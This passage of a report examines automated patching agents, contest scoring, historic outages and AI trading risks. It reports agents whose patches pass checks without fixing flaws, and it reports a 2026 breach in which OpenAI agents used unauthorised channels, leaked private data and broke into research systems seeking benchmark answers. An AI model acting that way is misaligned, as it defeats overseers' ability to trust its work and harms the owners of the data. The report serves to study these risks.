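A study with a firmer standard of correctness found a higher success rate but a similar problem. Researchers at Northwestern University gave agents 112 real bugs and checked the patches with tests that each project's maintainers wrote for the official fix. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that the newest model they tried, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. So about a third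 of the patches that stopped the crash did not do what the maintainers intended. The researchers call a patch that only hides the flaw "strictly worse than no fix at all", because people will believe the problem is solved.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored repairs

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, in which automated systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws with no human help. The scored part used 48 challenges based on real open-source programs, with 63 known flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws, modelling them on older ones.

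The organisers' scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), treated duplicate findings and duplicate patches differently. A team earned up to two points for a proof, meaning an input that reliably triggered the flaw, and up to six for a patch. Both values fell to half by the deadline. A second proof of the same flaw earned nothing but carried no penalty. A second patch for the same flaw also earned nothing, and it counted as an inaccurate submission. The organisers multiplied a team's points on each challenge by

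1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. Suppose a team sends one proof and four working patches for a single flaw. The proof and one patch count as accurate and the other three patches as inaccurate, so *r* is 2/5 and the team loses about 13% of its points on that challenge. With one patch it would lose nothing.

The penalty made teams merge their own duplicates. Four of the seven systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop every proof they had, and one of them waited at least an hour before submitting, in case it found a better set. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes how one finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, used "super patches" that could each fix two or more bugs. Zhang and colleagues link the two lowest accuracy rates, 31.7% and 23.3%, to bursts of invalid patches on a few challenges, probably because those teams generated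 patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

Systems can also mistake separate flaws for duplicates. One program in the final had five flaws in a single function that differed only by line number, and several systems treated them as one. In the same program, though, some systems noticed the repeated pattern and fixed every instance with one patch, including flaws for which they had no proof.

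These rules applied only within a team. If seven teams repaired the same flaw, all seven could score. The organisers tested each patch alone against the original program. The contest therefore rewarded teams for not flooding maintainers with their own duplicates, but it did not test whether repairs from different teams would work together.

Even so, its repairs did much better than those in FLAWED, and differences between the two tests explain much of the gap.

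| | FLAWED | AI Cyber Challenge final |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 6 recent ones with complex official fixes | 63, mostly written by the organisers, many with simple fixes |
| Starting information | Right or wrong, depending on the instructions | Usually a working proof |
| Patches counted | All attempts except suspected cheating | Only those a team chose to submit |
| Judges | The two models, with people reviewing disagreements | Automated tests, then people |
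| Patches judged correct | 26.0% | 83.8% and 79.2% for the top two teams |

Teams in the contest could discard doubtful patches before submitting them. One team submitted only correct patches but earned less than a third as many patch points as the winner. Zhang and his co-authors think strict filtering partly explains that team's perfect rate.

### Can agents merge and test one another's repairs?

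Agents can get past textual conflicts when they change the same code. Carlini says merge conflicts were frequent in his project but that Claude could work them out, and Cursor's workers managed without an integrator. In Anthropic's tests with an online game, Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes even when the agents shared files. None of these reports includes a count of merged versions that contained a semantic conflict or had lost an earlier repair. In all three cases, one operator ran every agent and controlled the code.

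There is better evidence that testing improves repairs. Zhang and his co-authors gave two simple patching agents, one of them Claude Code, a working proof of each of the 63 flaws. Experts then reviewed the patches that passed all the automatic checks and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's were wrong. For example, one patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls patches that merely pass the available checks "plausible" rather than correct.

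In the two highest-scoring systems, only 16% to 21% of submitted patches were wrong. The more accurate systems in the final tried each patch against several proofs, ran a fuzzer on the repaired program, or had a model review the result. These systems differed in other ways too, so the checks may not explain all of the improvement. Models have also become better at writing repairs. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, by the contest's winner, Team Atlanta, reports that the best agents of early 2026 correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and that about 80% of their patches were correct.

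The contest counted a patch only if it stopped every proof of the flaw that any team or the organisers had produced, so one team's proof could expose a weakness in another's patch. Trail of Bits, whose system came second, describes this as a way to lower a competitor's accuracy. Testing a patch against everyone's proofs is stricter than letting an agent test it against only its own, because an agent that misunderstands a flaw is likely to repeat the mistake in both its patch and its test.

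Tests can conflict as well. In the Northwestern study, one agent wrote a correct repair and added its own test, but the test clashed with the maintainers' test file, so the benchmark recorded a failure. An agent that overwrites a test file could also delete the test that protects an earlier repair.

Writing another patch is cheap. In FLAWED, an attempt cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation. Those prices don't include confirming that a patch fully closes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running the repaired program instead of only reading the code, and to keep experts on the software as the final reviewers.

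For two patches from different companies, that would mean running the merged program against both companies' proofs and tests. The contest's organisers could have done this, since every team sent them its proofs and patches. Companies that repair the same library usually have only their own, so the maintainers have to check the combination.

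## What happens when automated defenders and attackers share a running system?

Maintainers can test a combination of patches before releasing it, but programs that change a running system usually act without such a test. Each change takes effect immediately, while people are using the machines and other programs are still acting on their last reading of the system's state. The best public accounts of such conflicts concern a worm, antivirus products and the software that manages a cloud service. None of these was an AI agent, but the accounts are detailed enough to show how one program's sensible action can disrupt another's.

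### A worm that installed a patch

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through Windows computers. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, generally without anyone opening a file. About a month earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Blaster exploited, but many machines still lacked it. On 18 August another worm appeared, which security companies named Welchia or Nachi. *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003) describes how Welchia deleted Blaster from each computer it entered, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and then restarted the machine.

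Welchia looked for new targets by sending short test messages across the network, and the combined traffic from all its copies swamped large companies' networks. Some staff could not reach critical systems. The security company Symantec complained that the worm was also stopping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Installing the patch did not fully protect a company, because Welchia could also enter through a separate flaw in Microsoft's web server software.

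The US Navy's internal network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software could detect that worm. The Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and planned to install it that same week. Its antivirus software could not yet detect Welchia, which nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The network had 96,815 users, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003), so the worm may have disrupted about half of it. Weaver (2003), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, cited a report that put the share at three quarters and called the case the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of defensive worms.

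Welchia's repairs were unreliable too. Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, which could leave the flaw open and interfere with the official version. The patch did not appear in Windows' list of installed programs, even after an administrator had installed the official version on top, but the system's event log recorded it as installed. An administrator would therefore have thought the machine unprotected or safe depending on which record they checked.

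Defenders' reactions could do as much harm as the worm. In September, Welchia reached the US State Department's unclassified network, and for nine hours embassies could not check visa applicants against a database of suspected terrorists and criminals, so they issued no visas. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that the virus had crippled the database. But in IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a department spokeswoman later said that the worm never infected the database and that the department had disconnected the database as a precaution. If she was right, the quarantine caused the whole interruption.

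### Antivirus products and the January 2018 updates

Welchia acted without its victims' permission, but two programs that a computer's owner has chosen can also clash. While testing its security updates for January 2018, Microsoft (2018) found that some antivirus products were making unsupported calls into the memory of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. With the updates installed, those calls could crash a computer and leave it unable to start.

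Microsoft responded by withholding the updates from any computer whose antivirus product might be incompatible. It asked each antivirus company to confirm that its product was safe by setting a particular value in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Windows then offered the updates only to computers that had the value. Microsoft's own antivirus products set it automatically.

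Like the one-bit messages of Contractor and colleagues' simulated defenders, the value worked because both sides knew how to respond to it. But a missing value could mean several things. The antivirus product might be incompatible, the computer might have been switched off and missed its antivirus update, or it might have had no antivirus product at all, which was the default on Windows 7. Microsoft told owners who couldn't install one to set the value by hand. Windows treated all computers without the value alike. On Windows 8.1 and earlier versions, they would get neither the January updates nor any later ones, so a measure that prevented crashes also left some machines open to attack.

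Microsoft lifted the requirement for Windows 10 on 13 March and for Windows 7 and 8.1 on 10 April, once its data showed that most products were compatible. After that, it blocked updates only where it knew of a problem with a particular product. The requirement had left customers without patches if a company failed to respond, but lifting it meant that an undiscovered incompatibility could crash their computers. Microsoft did not publish how many computers crashed or how many went without updates.

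### How Amazon's programs emptied an address record

The clearest published case of automated processes undoing one another's work is the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. The two processes that conflicted were ordinary programs that one company had written to work together, and neither was an AI or a security agent.

Automated programs managed the addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service that many companies and much of AWS itself rely on. Before a program can connect to DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly drew up a new plan of which addresses DNS should return. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. AWS ran the copies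 in separate locations so that updates would continue if one failed.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later gave more detail in a talk, and Kazuya published an automatic transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The sequence below combines the two accounts, with A and B standing for the Enactors that collided.

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began applying it to DynamoDB's various names.
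2. A fell behind. An Enactor had to hold a lock on a name before changing it, and A failed to get the lock several times in a row, which was very unusual.
3. The Planner went on producing newer plans. Enactor B took the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. B started its clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.
5. A finally got its lock and wrote its old plan over B's new one at the main name for the Northern Virginia region. A did not repeat the check it had made at the start.
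6. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because of its age, although the plan was now in use. The directory then had no address to give for DynamoDB in that region.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which separate processes finish. The designers had expected that an Enactor might occasionally put back an older plan, and considered this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not expected the plan to be old enough for the clean-up to delete. The next update could not correct the empty record because each update also saved a link to the previous plan, in case an operator wanted to go back to it, and the code failed when that plan was missing. None of the Enactors could proceed, so people had to restore the record by hand.

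The locks correctly stopped two Enactors from changing the same name at once, but an Enactor could still act on old information when its turn came. Optimistic concurrency control, which Cursor adopted for its coding agents, would probably have prevented the outage by rejecting A's outdated write at step 5. A clean-up that skipped any plan in use would probably have prevented it too.

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause 50 minutes later. According to Howard, one alarm had pointed straight to it, but they missed it among hundreds of others. Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes.

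By then the failure had spread to other automated systems. The program that manages AWS's physical servers needed DynamoDB to keep its hold on each machine, and many of those holds had lapsed. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to re-establish so many at once that the attempts expired before finishing and had to be queued again. Engineers had to limit new work and restart parts of the program. Later in the morning, a system that checks the health of network equipment began testing new servers before their network settings had arrived. It repeatedly took working equipment out of service and put it back when the next check succeeded. Engineers switched off part of this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Services did not fully recover until the afternoon, more than 14 hours after the outage began.

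AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide while it looked for the fault. Howard said a fix was in every region by 28 October. He said an ordinary test might run a million times without hitting the timing that caused the failure. His team instead built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system could reach, and compared it with the code. The original design was correct, but the code had gradually departed from it in small details.

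### Cloudflare's outage during a rush of patching

Defenders are especially likely to be changing the same systems at once in the days after someone publishes a serious flaw in widely used software. One such flaw, in React Server Components, which many websites use, became public in early December 2025. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and filters out attacks, examined only the first 128 kilobytes of each incoming request. It decided to raise the limit to a megabyte to protect customers who had not yet patched the flaw.

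Cloudflare (2025) explains that it was introducing this change gradually when staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so on 5 December the staff turned it off, using a different system that sends changes to every server within seconds. On an older version of Cloudflare's software, this triggered a years-old bug, and affected websites returned errors to nearly every visitor. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles.

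The outage came from a side task that seemed too minor to need the precautions Cloudflare was taking with the protective change itself, which did no harm. A similar outage had occurred on 18 November, also after a change meant to protect customers, and the company had not finished the safeguards it promised then. On 19 December Cloudflare (2025) published a plan to limit the effects of such errors and prioritized it above all its other work.

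Like the CrowdStrike crash, this was one company's fault rather than a coordination failure, but it could easily have led to one. A website owner who had installed the React patch that morning and then saw every page fail would have had good reason to suspect the patch and remove it. An agent instructed to undo any change followed by errors might have removed the patch within seconds, leaving the site exposed after Cloudflare recovered.

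### Intruders who shut out their rivals

Attackers also get in one another's way, and some have installed patches to prevent it. In August 2025 the security company Red Canary described intruders who broke into cloud servers through a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. A fix had been available for nearly two years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attacker “Patches” Vulnerability Post Exploitation to Lock Out Competition* reports that the intruders installed the fix themselves after arranging another way to return. Red Canary's researchers think the intruders wanted to keep competitors out and avoid notice, since a rival's clumsy attempt might alert the owner.

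Attackers had already used the tactic of closing a flaw while keeping their own access. *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor* (Ballenthin and Madeley, 2020) and SecurityWeek both described an intruder who broke into Citrix network devices, removed other attackers' programs and blocked further use of the flaw, but kept private access. The Welchia worm may have been an earlier example. A 2003 security notice, preserved in a web archive at the University of North Texas, disputed newspapers' description of it as a "good worm" because it left a way for someone to send commands to the computer. The notice argued that Welchia closed the flaw to stop later worms from using it to remove Welchia.

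An agent that measures safety by counting patched machines would count the compromised ActiveMQ servers as repaired, and it might even stop another agent from investigating them. If there were a record of who installed each patch, the owner could check it and notice that something was wrong.

Other attackers did not try to exclude one another. Sophos' *Hive, LockBit and BlackCat Ransomware Gangs Consecutively Attack the Same Network* (2022) describes three groups that hit one car-parts supplier with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. LockBit and Hive struck within two hours of each other on 1 May 2022. HKCERT's *Automotive supplier breached by 3 ransomware gangs in 2 weeks* adds that LockBit's program was still running when Hive's began, so each kept finding files that the other had not yet encrypted. BlackCat arrived on 15 May,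 while the supplier's staff were still restoring their systems.

Some files ended up encrypted three times. To recover one without a backup, the supplier would have needed a key from each of the three groups and had to apply them in reverse order. BlackCat also deleted the traces of all three intrusions, so investigators lost evidence of who had done what. Sophos found no sign that the groups were working together. It noted that ransomware groups rarely seem hostile to one another, whereas programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency normally shut down any rival on the same machine. One likely reason is that miners compete for the same processor, while each ransomware group can make its own demand.

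### The Cyber Grand Challenge

All these programs ran on real networks, where nobody could repeat the event under controlled conditions. DARPA created a controlled version, the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. It was the first hacking tournament played entirely by computers, with seven automated systems attacking one another and defending themselves for nearly $4 million in prizes. Each system had its own server running the same set of programs. It could patch its own copies and earned points for proving flaws in its opponents' copies.

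The organisers knew that a team could make a program perfectly secure by replacing it with one that did nothing. They therefore tested whether each patched program still worked and whether it had slowed down. According to fuzyll, in *The Only Winning Move*, a blog post that takes the formula from DARPA's brochure, the score for each program was

availability × security × evaluation × 100

where evaluation measured success against opponents. Because the terms are multiplied, a program that stopped working scored nothing, however secure it was. A patch that cut availability by 40% lowered the score unless it raised the security term by more than two thirds (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67). If no opponent was exploiting the flaw, patching it could only cost points.

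DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, had the top score. Computerworld reported that Mayhem won despite being out of action for most of the last 30 rounds, and remarked that doing nothing sometimes helps in such contests while others struggle with their own problems. It also reported that Raytheon's system, Rubeus, slowed down after issuing a patch. These are two anecdotes from one day, and Mayhem may have won because it had already built up a large lead. Still, the scoring penalized teams for the side effects of their own patches, whereas on a shared network those side effects often affect someone else.

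### Contests between AI agents

Language-model agents have since played the same kind of game. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 contests between pairs of AI teams. Each team tried to capture "flags", files on the opponent's machine that prove a successful break-in, while protecting its own. The attacking and defending agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The most common result was a 200–200 draw, in which neither team captured a flag and both kept their services running.

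Defenders patched a vulnerability in 25 of the 46 deployments (54.3%), and attackers got into the opposing machine in 13 (28.3%). The difference was statistically significant, but it disappeared when the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service available and stopped every intrusion. Many patches therefore damaged the service or failed to keep the attacker out.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026), which argues that agents should take over much of the work of keeping products secure under European law, overstates the second result by describing it as an equilibrium between attack and defence. With 46 deployments on each side, a standard test could reliably detect only a gap of around 20 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a sizeable advantage for either side. The many draws may mean either that the defence was good or that the attackers were too weak to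 test it.

The designers tried to prevent harmful repairs through the agents' instructions. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which includes the same type of contest, instructs each defender to keep the service running while patching it, check its status regularly, and back up every file before changing it. Checking is easy in a contest because a status page shows immediately whether the service is up. A company's network may have no single page that shows whether a repair has broken something in another department.

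Tests from 2026 produced more varied results. *Certifying Ghosts* cites trials in which defending agents monitored a system and responded in real time. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) measured how well agents could attack and repair software, including flaws that were still secret and had no public fix. Whether they did better at attack or repair depended on the test environment, the AI system and the type of weakness. Some repairs passed the initial checks but failed against a later attack. A contest that ended after the first attack would have scored those repairs as successes.

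In the 2016 and 2025 contests, every machine had one defending team, so no agent had to share its server with another company's defender or work out whether a strange change came from an ally's patch or an intruder. These contests therefore measure the damage a defender does to its own service, but not the damage defenders do to each other.

AI agents have caused at least one serious live incident, the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* reports that OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, coordinated through channels they were not authorised to use and copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems while looking for answers to a benchmark. The incident shows agents cooperating in ways their operator had not intended, but neither it nor any of the older incidents shows AI agents from separate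 organisations spoiling one another's repairs on a live system, or indicates how often this happens.

Such a collision could be hard to recognise. Howard's team had to line up megabytes of logs from three systems to reconstruct the race between the Enactors, and AWS owned all three. If different companies had owned the programs, each company would have had only part of the record, and A's log would have shown nothing worse than a delayed update. The formal model depended on the Enactors following fixed rules. An agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same situation each time, as Claude did in Snyk's repeated scans, so engineers could not list in advance everything it might do.

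## What do automated trading failures teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Collisions between different companies' programs are best documented in financial markets. Thousands of automated traders act on the same exchanges within fractions of a second, each reacting to price changes that its rivals helped cause. When a market breaks down, American regulators can demand records from every firm involved, and they often publish what they find. Nobody has comparable records for agents that patch the same software, so trading is the usual comparison. The Flash Crash of 2010 involved many firms' programs reacting to one another, while Knight Capital's loss in 2012, often cited alongside it, came from the firm's own botched update.

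### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated and wrote a joint report. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote that report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

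The report traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

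High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. Their programs buy and resell within moments and avoid holding much, so they soon began selling as well. The report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describes them passing the same contracts back and forth like a "hot potato". Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but their combined holding grew by only about 200.

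This was dangerous because the fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume alone. For every 1,000 contracts that other programs traded with each other, it could sell another 90. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large order, but here much of the volume came from traders trying to sell what they had just bought.

By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the market, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place until the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices then steadied and soon began to rise.

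Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and his co-authors had a record of every E-mini trade and the accounts on both sides. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and these made up about a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. The group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of the fund's order. Its buying was related to price movements in much the same way during the fall as on the earlier days, although it sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively just before the pause.

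A supervisor watching each fast trader for unusual behaviour might therefore have found little to report. The same could happen with security agents if each follows a rule that works well until many other agents act on the same system.

### Was the large order to blame?

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, explain the crash differently, arguing that arbitrage broke down between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that follows the same index. Arbitrageurs normally keep the two prices in line by buying whichever is relatively cheap and selling the other. Without this link, they argue, sellers in each market had to rely on the buyers already there.

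In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen describes the fund as a victim. It sold most of its contracts in the minutes after arbitrage broke down, when the E-mini was unusually cheap. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than others were offering for SPY. Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that the bad prices cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

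The regulators' figures partly support this. The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the other 40,000 later. But 35,000 was almost nine times as many as the high-frequency traders ever held, which makes it hard to treat the order as harmless. Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group of traders that included arbitrageurs absorbed most of the excess selling. Both explanations could therefore be right, with the order too large for the market to handle without arbitrageurs and prices collapsing when they stopped buying.

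Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen says the cause is still unknown. Other suspected causes include a technical fault and fraud by a trader. Even with a record of every trade, investigators could establish the order of events more firmly than the cause.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

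To prepare for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight updated the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to market. This software ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the new code to only seven, and no second person checked. The eighth server still had code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once turned Power Peg on. The same order therefore triggered the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and did not retest Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders without a limit. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were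 complete, but did not pass that information to the server.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. While trying to stop the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

From about 8 a.m., an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

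This failure came from a partial patch. It affected other firms, since Knight accounted for over half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, but those firms' programs did not cause the fault. Like the CrowdStrike outage, it was therefore not a coordination failure under Hammond and colleagues' rule. It is still relevant to agents that install patches, because it shows that updating most of a system can be worse than updating none of it if the old and new versions interpret the same message differently. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the loss.

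### Market controls and the evidence for them

Regulators and exchanges use several kinds of control, some of which existed before 2010. The table shows how each applies to the two failures.

| Control | How it works | Effect on the two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Pauses trading in one security, or the whole market, after a sharp move | A five-second pause came just before the E-mini recovered |
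| Price bands | Block trades too far from a recent average price | Would have blocked the most extreme share trades in 2010 |
| Pre-trade controls | A broker's system rejects orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently repeated | Could have stopped Knight's orders early |
| Self-trade prevention | An exchange refuses to match two orders from the same firm | Little effect on contracts passing between different firms |
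| Consolidated audit trail | Records orders and trades across US share and options markets, with the customer behind each | Would have helped investigators afterwards, but does not cover futures such as the E-mini |

The five-second pause in E-mini trading is the best-known evidence for circuit breakers. E-mini prices stopped falling immediately afterwards, while many shares without a pause continued to fall. But this was a single event, and the E-mini might have recovered anyway, since buyers had good reason to return at such low prices. After the crash, the SEC worked with exchanges to add pauses for individual stocks.

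Price bands later replaced those pauses. They stop trades at extreme prices, but they can also cause trouble in related securities. On 24 August 2015, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. When some of the shares a fund holds are not trading, arbitrageurs struggle to value the fund, so they are less willing to bring its price back into line. A pause that helps one market can therefore weaken the link that Menkveld and Yueshen consider essential.

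Knight is evidence that a rule requiring pre-trade controls does not ensure that those controls work. The SEC's market access rule required brokers to block erroneous orders and stop trading that exceeded a preset financial limit. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

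Self-trade prevention addresses the narrower problem of two programs at one firm accidentally trading with each other. Like the AI Cyber Challenge's penalty for duplicate patches, it does not cover programs run by anyone else.

Daly argued in *The Telltale Trade* that the audit trail and the new circuit breakers left regulators with little more to do, but the audit trail was then only a proposal. The SEC ordered the exchanges to create it in 2012, and brokers didn't begin reporting to it until 2020. A common record took years to build even though a regulator could compel everyone to take part.

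No one can count the crashes that these controls have prevented. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, expected the reforms to help but did not rule out another crash with a different trigger. The US government bond market had a similar sudden swing on 15 October 2014. The evidence that particular controls can block particular errors is stronger than the evidence that they make a whole market stable.

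### AI traders that act alike

The trading programs of 2010 followed fairly simple rules. Regulators now worry that trading agents built on language models will respond alike because they share models, data or instructions. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in *Agents of change* in June 2026 that such agents could amplify price swings in a crisis. Breeden also said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is working with other central banks to simulate what makes agents herd, or all move in the same direction. It is also considering whether markets need a "kill switch" that could halt trading by faulty AI models everywhere at once.

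The Bank of England began this work amid criticism that it was too passive. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see". By November, the Bank said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups. Traders believe that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will protect their jobs for a while, according to St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026).

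Experiments have found mixed evidence that language models herd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. In other studies, similar prompts produced similar trades, and models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions.

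Acting alike can even help if the agents are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which some traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced these traders, prices moved closer to the asset's true value, with each of the three models tested. Acting alike is dangerous when the agents share bad information. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a simulation in which traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models acted more alike.

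It also cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. A standard formula helps explain how this can happen. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have a correlation of ρ, then *n* forecasters are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten forecasters are worth 1.4 when ρ is about 0.68. At that level of correlation, even a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. Security agents that share a model may add little to one another for the same reason.

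Herding requires no agreement between agents, but some researchers and officials also worry about collusion. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators with good information could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has also warned of collusion.

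These warnings are about what could happen. None of the studies in the survey recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

### How far the comparison holds

Traders have less reason to share their plans than defenders with a common goal, because when a fund announces a large sale, others can sell first and push the price down. But market controls depend on a single venue, common rules, reversible trades and identified participants, and shared software often has no equivalent of any of these.

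The E-mini traded on one exchange, so that exchange could pause all trading in it. This was unusual even in finance. Yueshen counted 12 exchanges for US shares, plus private trading venues, and Madhavan found that this fragmentation helped explain extreme price movements. Software is much more scattered. The maintainers of a library can stop accepting changes for a day, but they cannot pause the copies already running inside other companies' products.

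A trading halt stops buyers and sellers together, while a pause in patching stops only the defenders. A five-second pause would hardly matter, but a pause of a few days could give attackers time to exploit a published flaw, as happened with BeyondTrust.

Automated traders work under common rules that agents probing and patching shared systems lack. Every order for E-mini futures goes through the same matching system, which favours the best price and then the earliest order. US brokers must also have controls against duplicate orders, but no equivalent duty applies to someone whose agent sends duplicate bug reports. Projects such as curl and the Linux kernel set their own reporting rules, and each company decides what agents may do on its network, but attackers follow none of these rules.

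After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. They cancelled very few of Knight's trades, which is why its loss was so large. Exchanges can reverse trades, then, but their policy determines which ones they reverse. Maintainers can likewise restore an earlier version of a file in Git. But they cannot make attackers forget a flaw that an agent has revealed, and a company cannot make data secret again once an intruder has copied it while the company's defences were down.

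E-mini traders could see prices and quantities but not who was behind them, which protected their secrets from rivals. Regulators could see the account on each side of every trade, so investigators could reconstruct what happened, and Kirilenko and his colleagues could separate 16 fast traders from thousands of others. Agents working on shared software, by contrast, have no common register of accounts. A maintainer may know only the username on a bug report, and a company under attack may see only the internet address from which an agent connected.

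## Why is one agent's activity blamed on another?

A company can see from an internet address which connection a probe last came through, but it still has to work out what sent the probe, who was behind it and what they wanted. An investigator can get one of these answers right and another wrong, though people often treat them as a single question of attribution.

- *Which program acted?* It might be an AI agent, an ordinary scanner or a person typing commands. If it was an agent, it ran on a particular model with particular instructions.
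- *Who ran it?* The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the program, who may have rented both the model and the machine.
- *For what purpose?* The operator might want to steal data, test a client's defences or measure the internet, with or without the permission of the system's owner.

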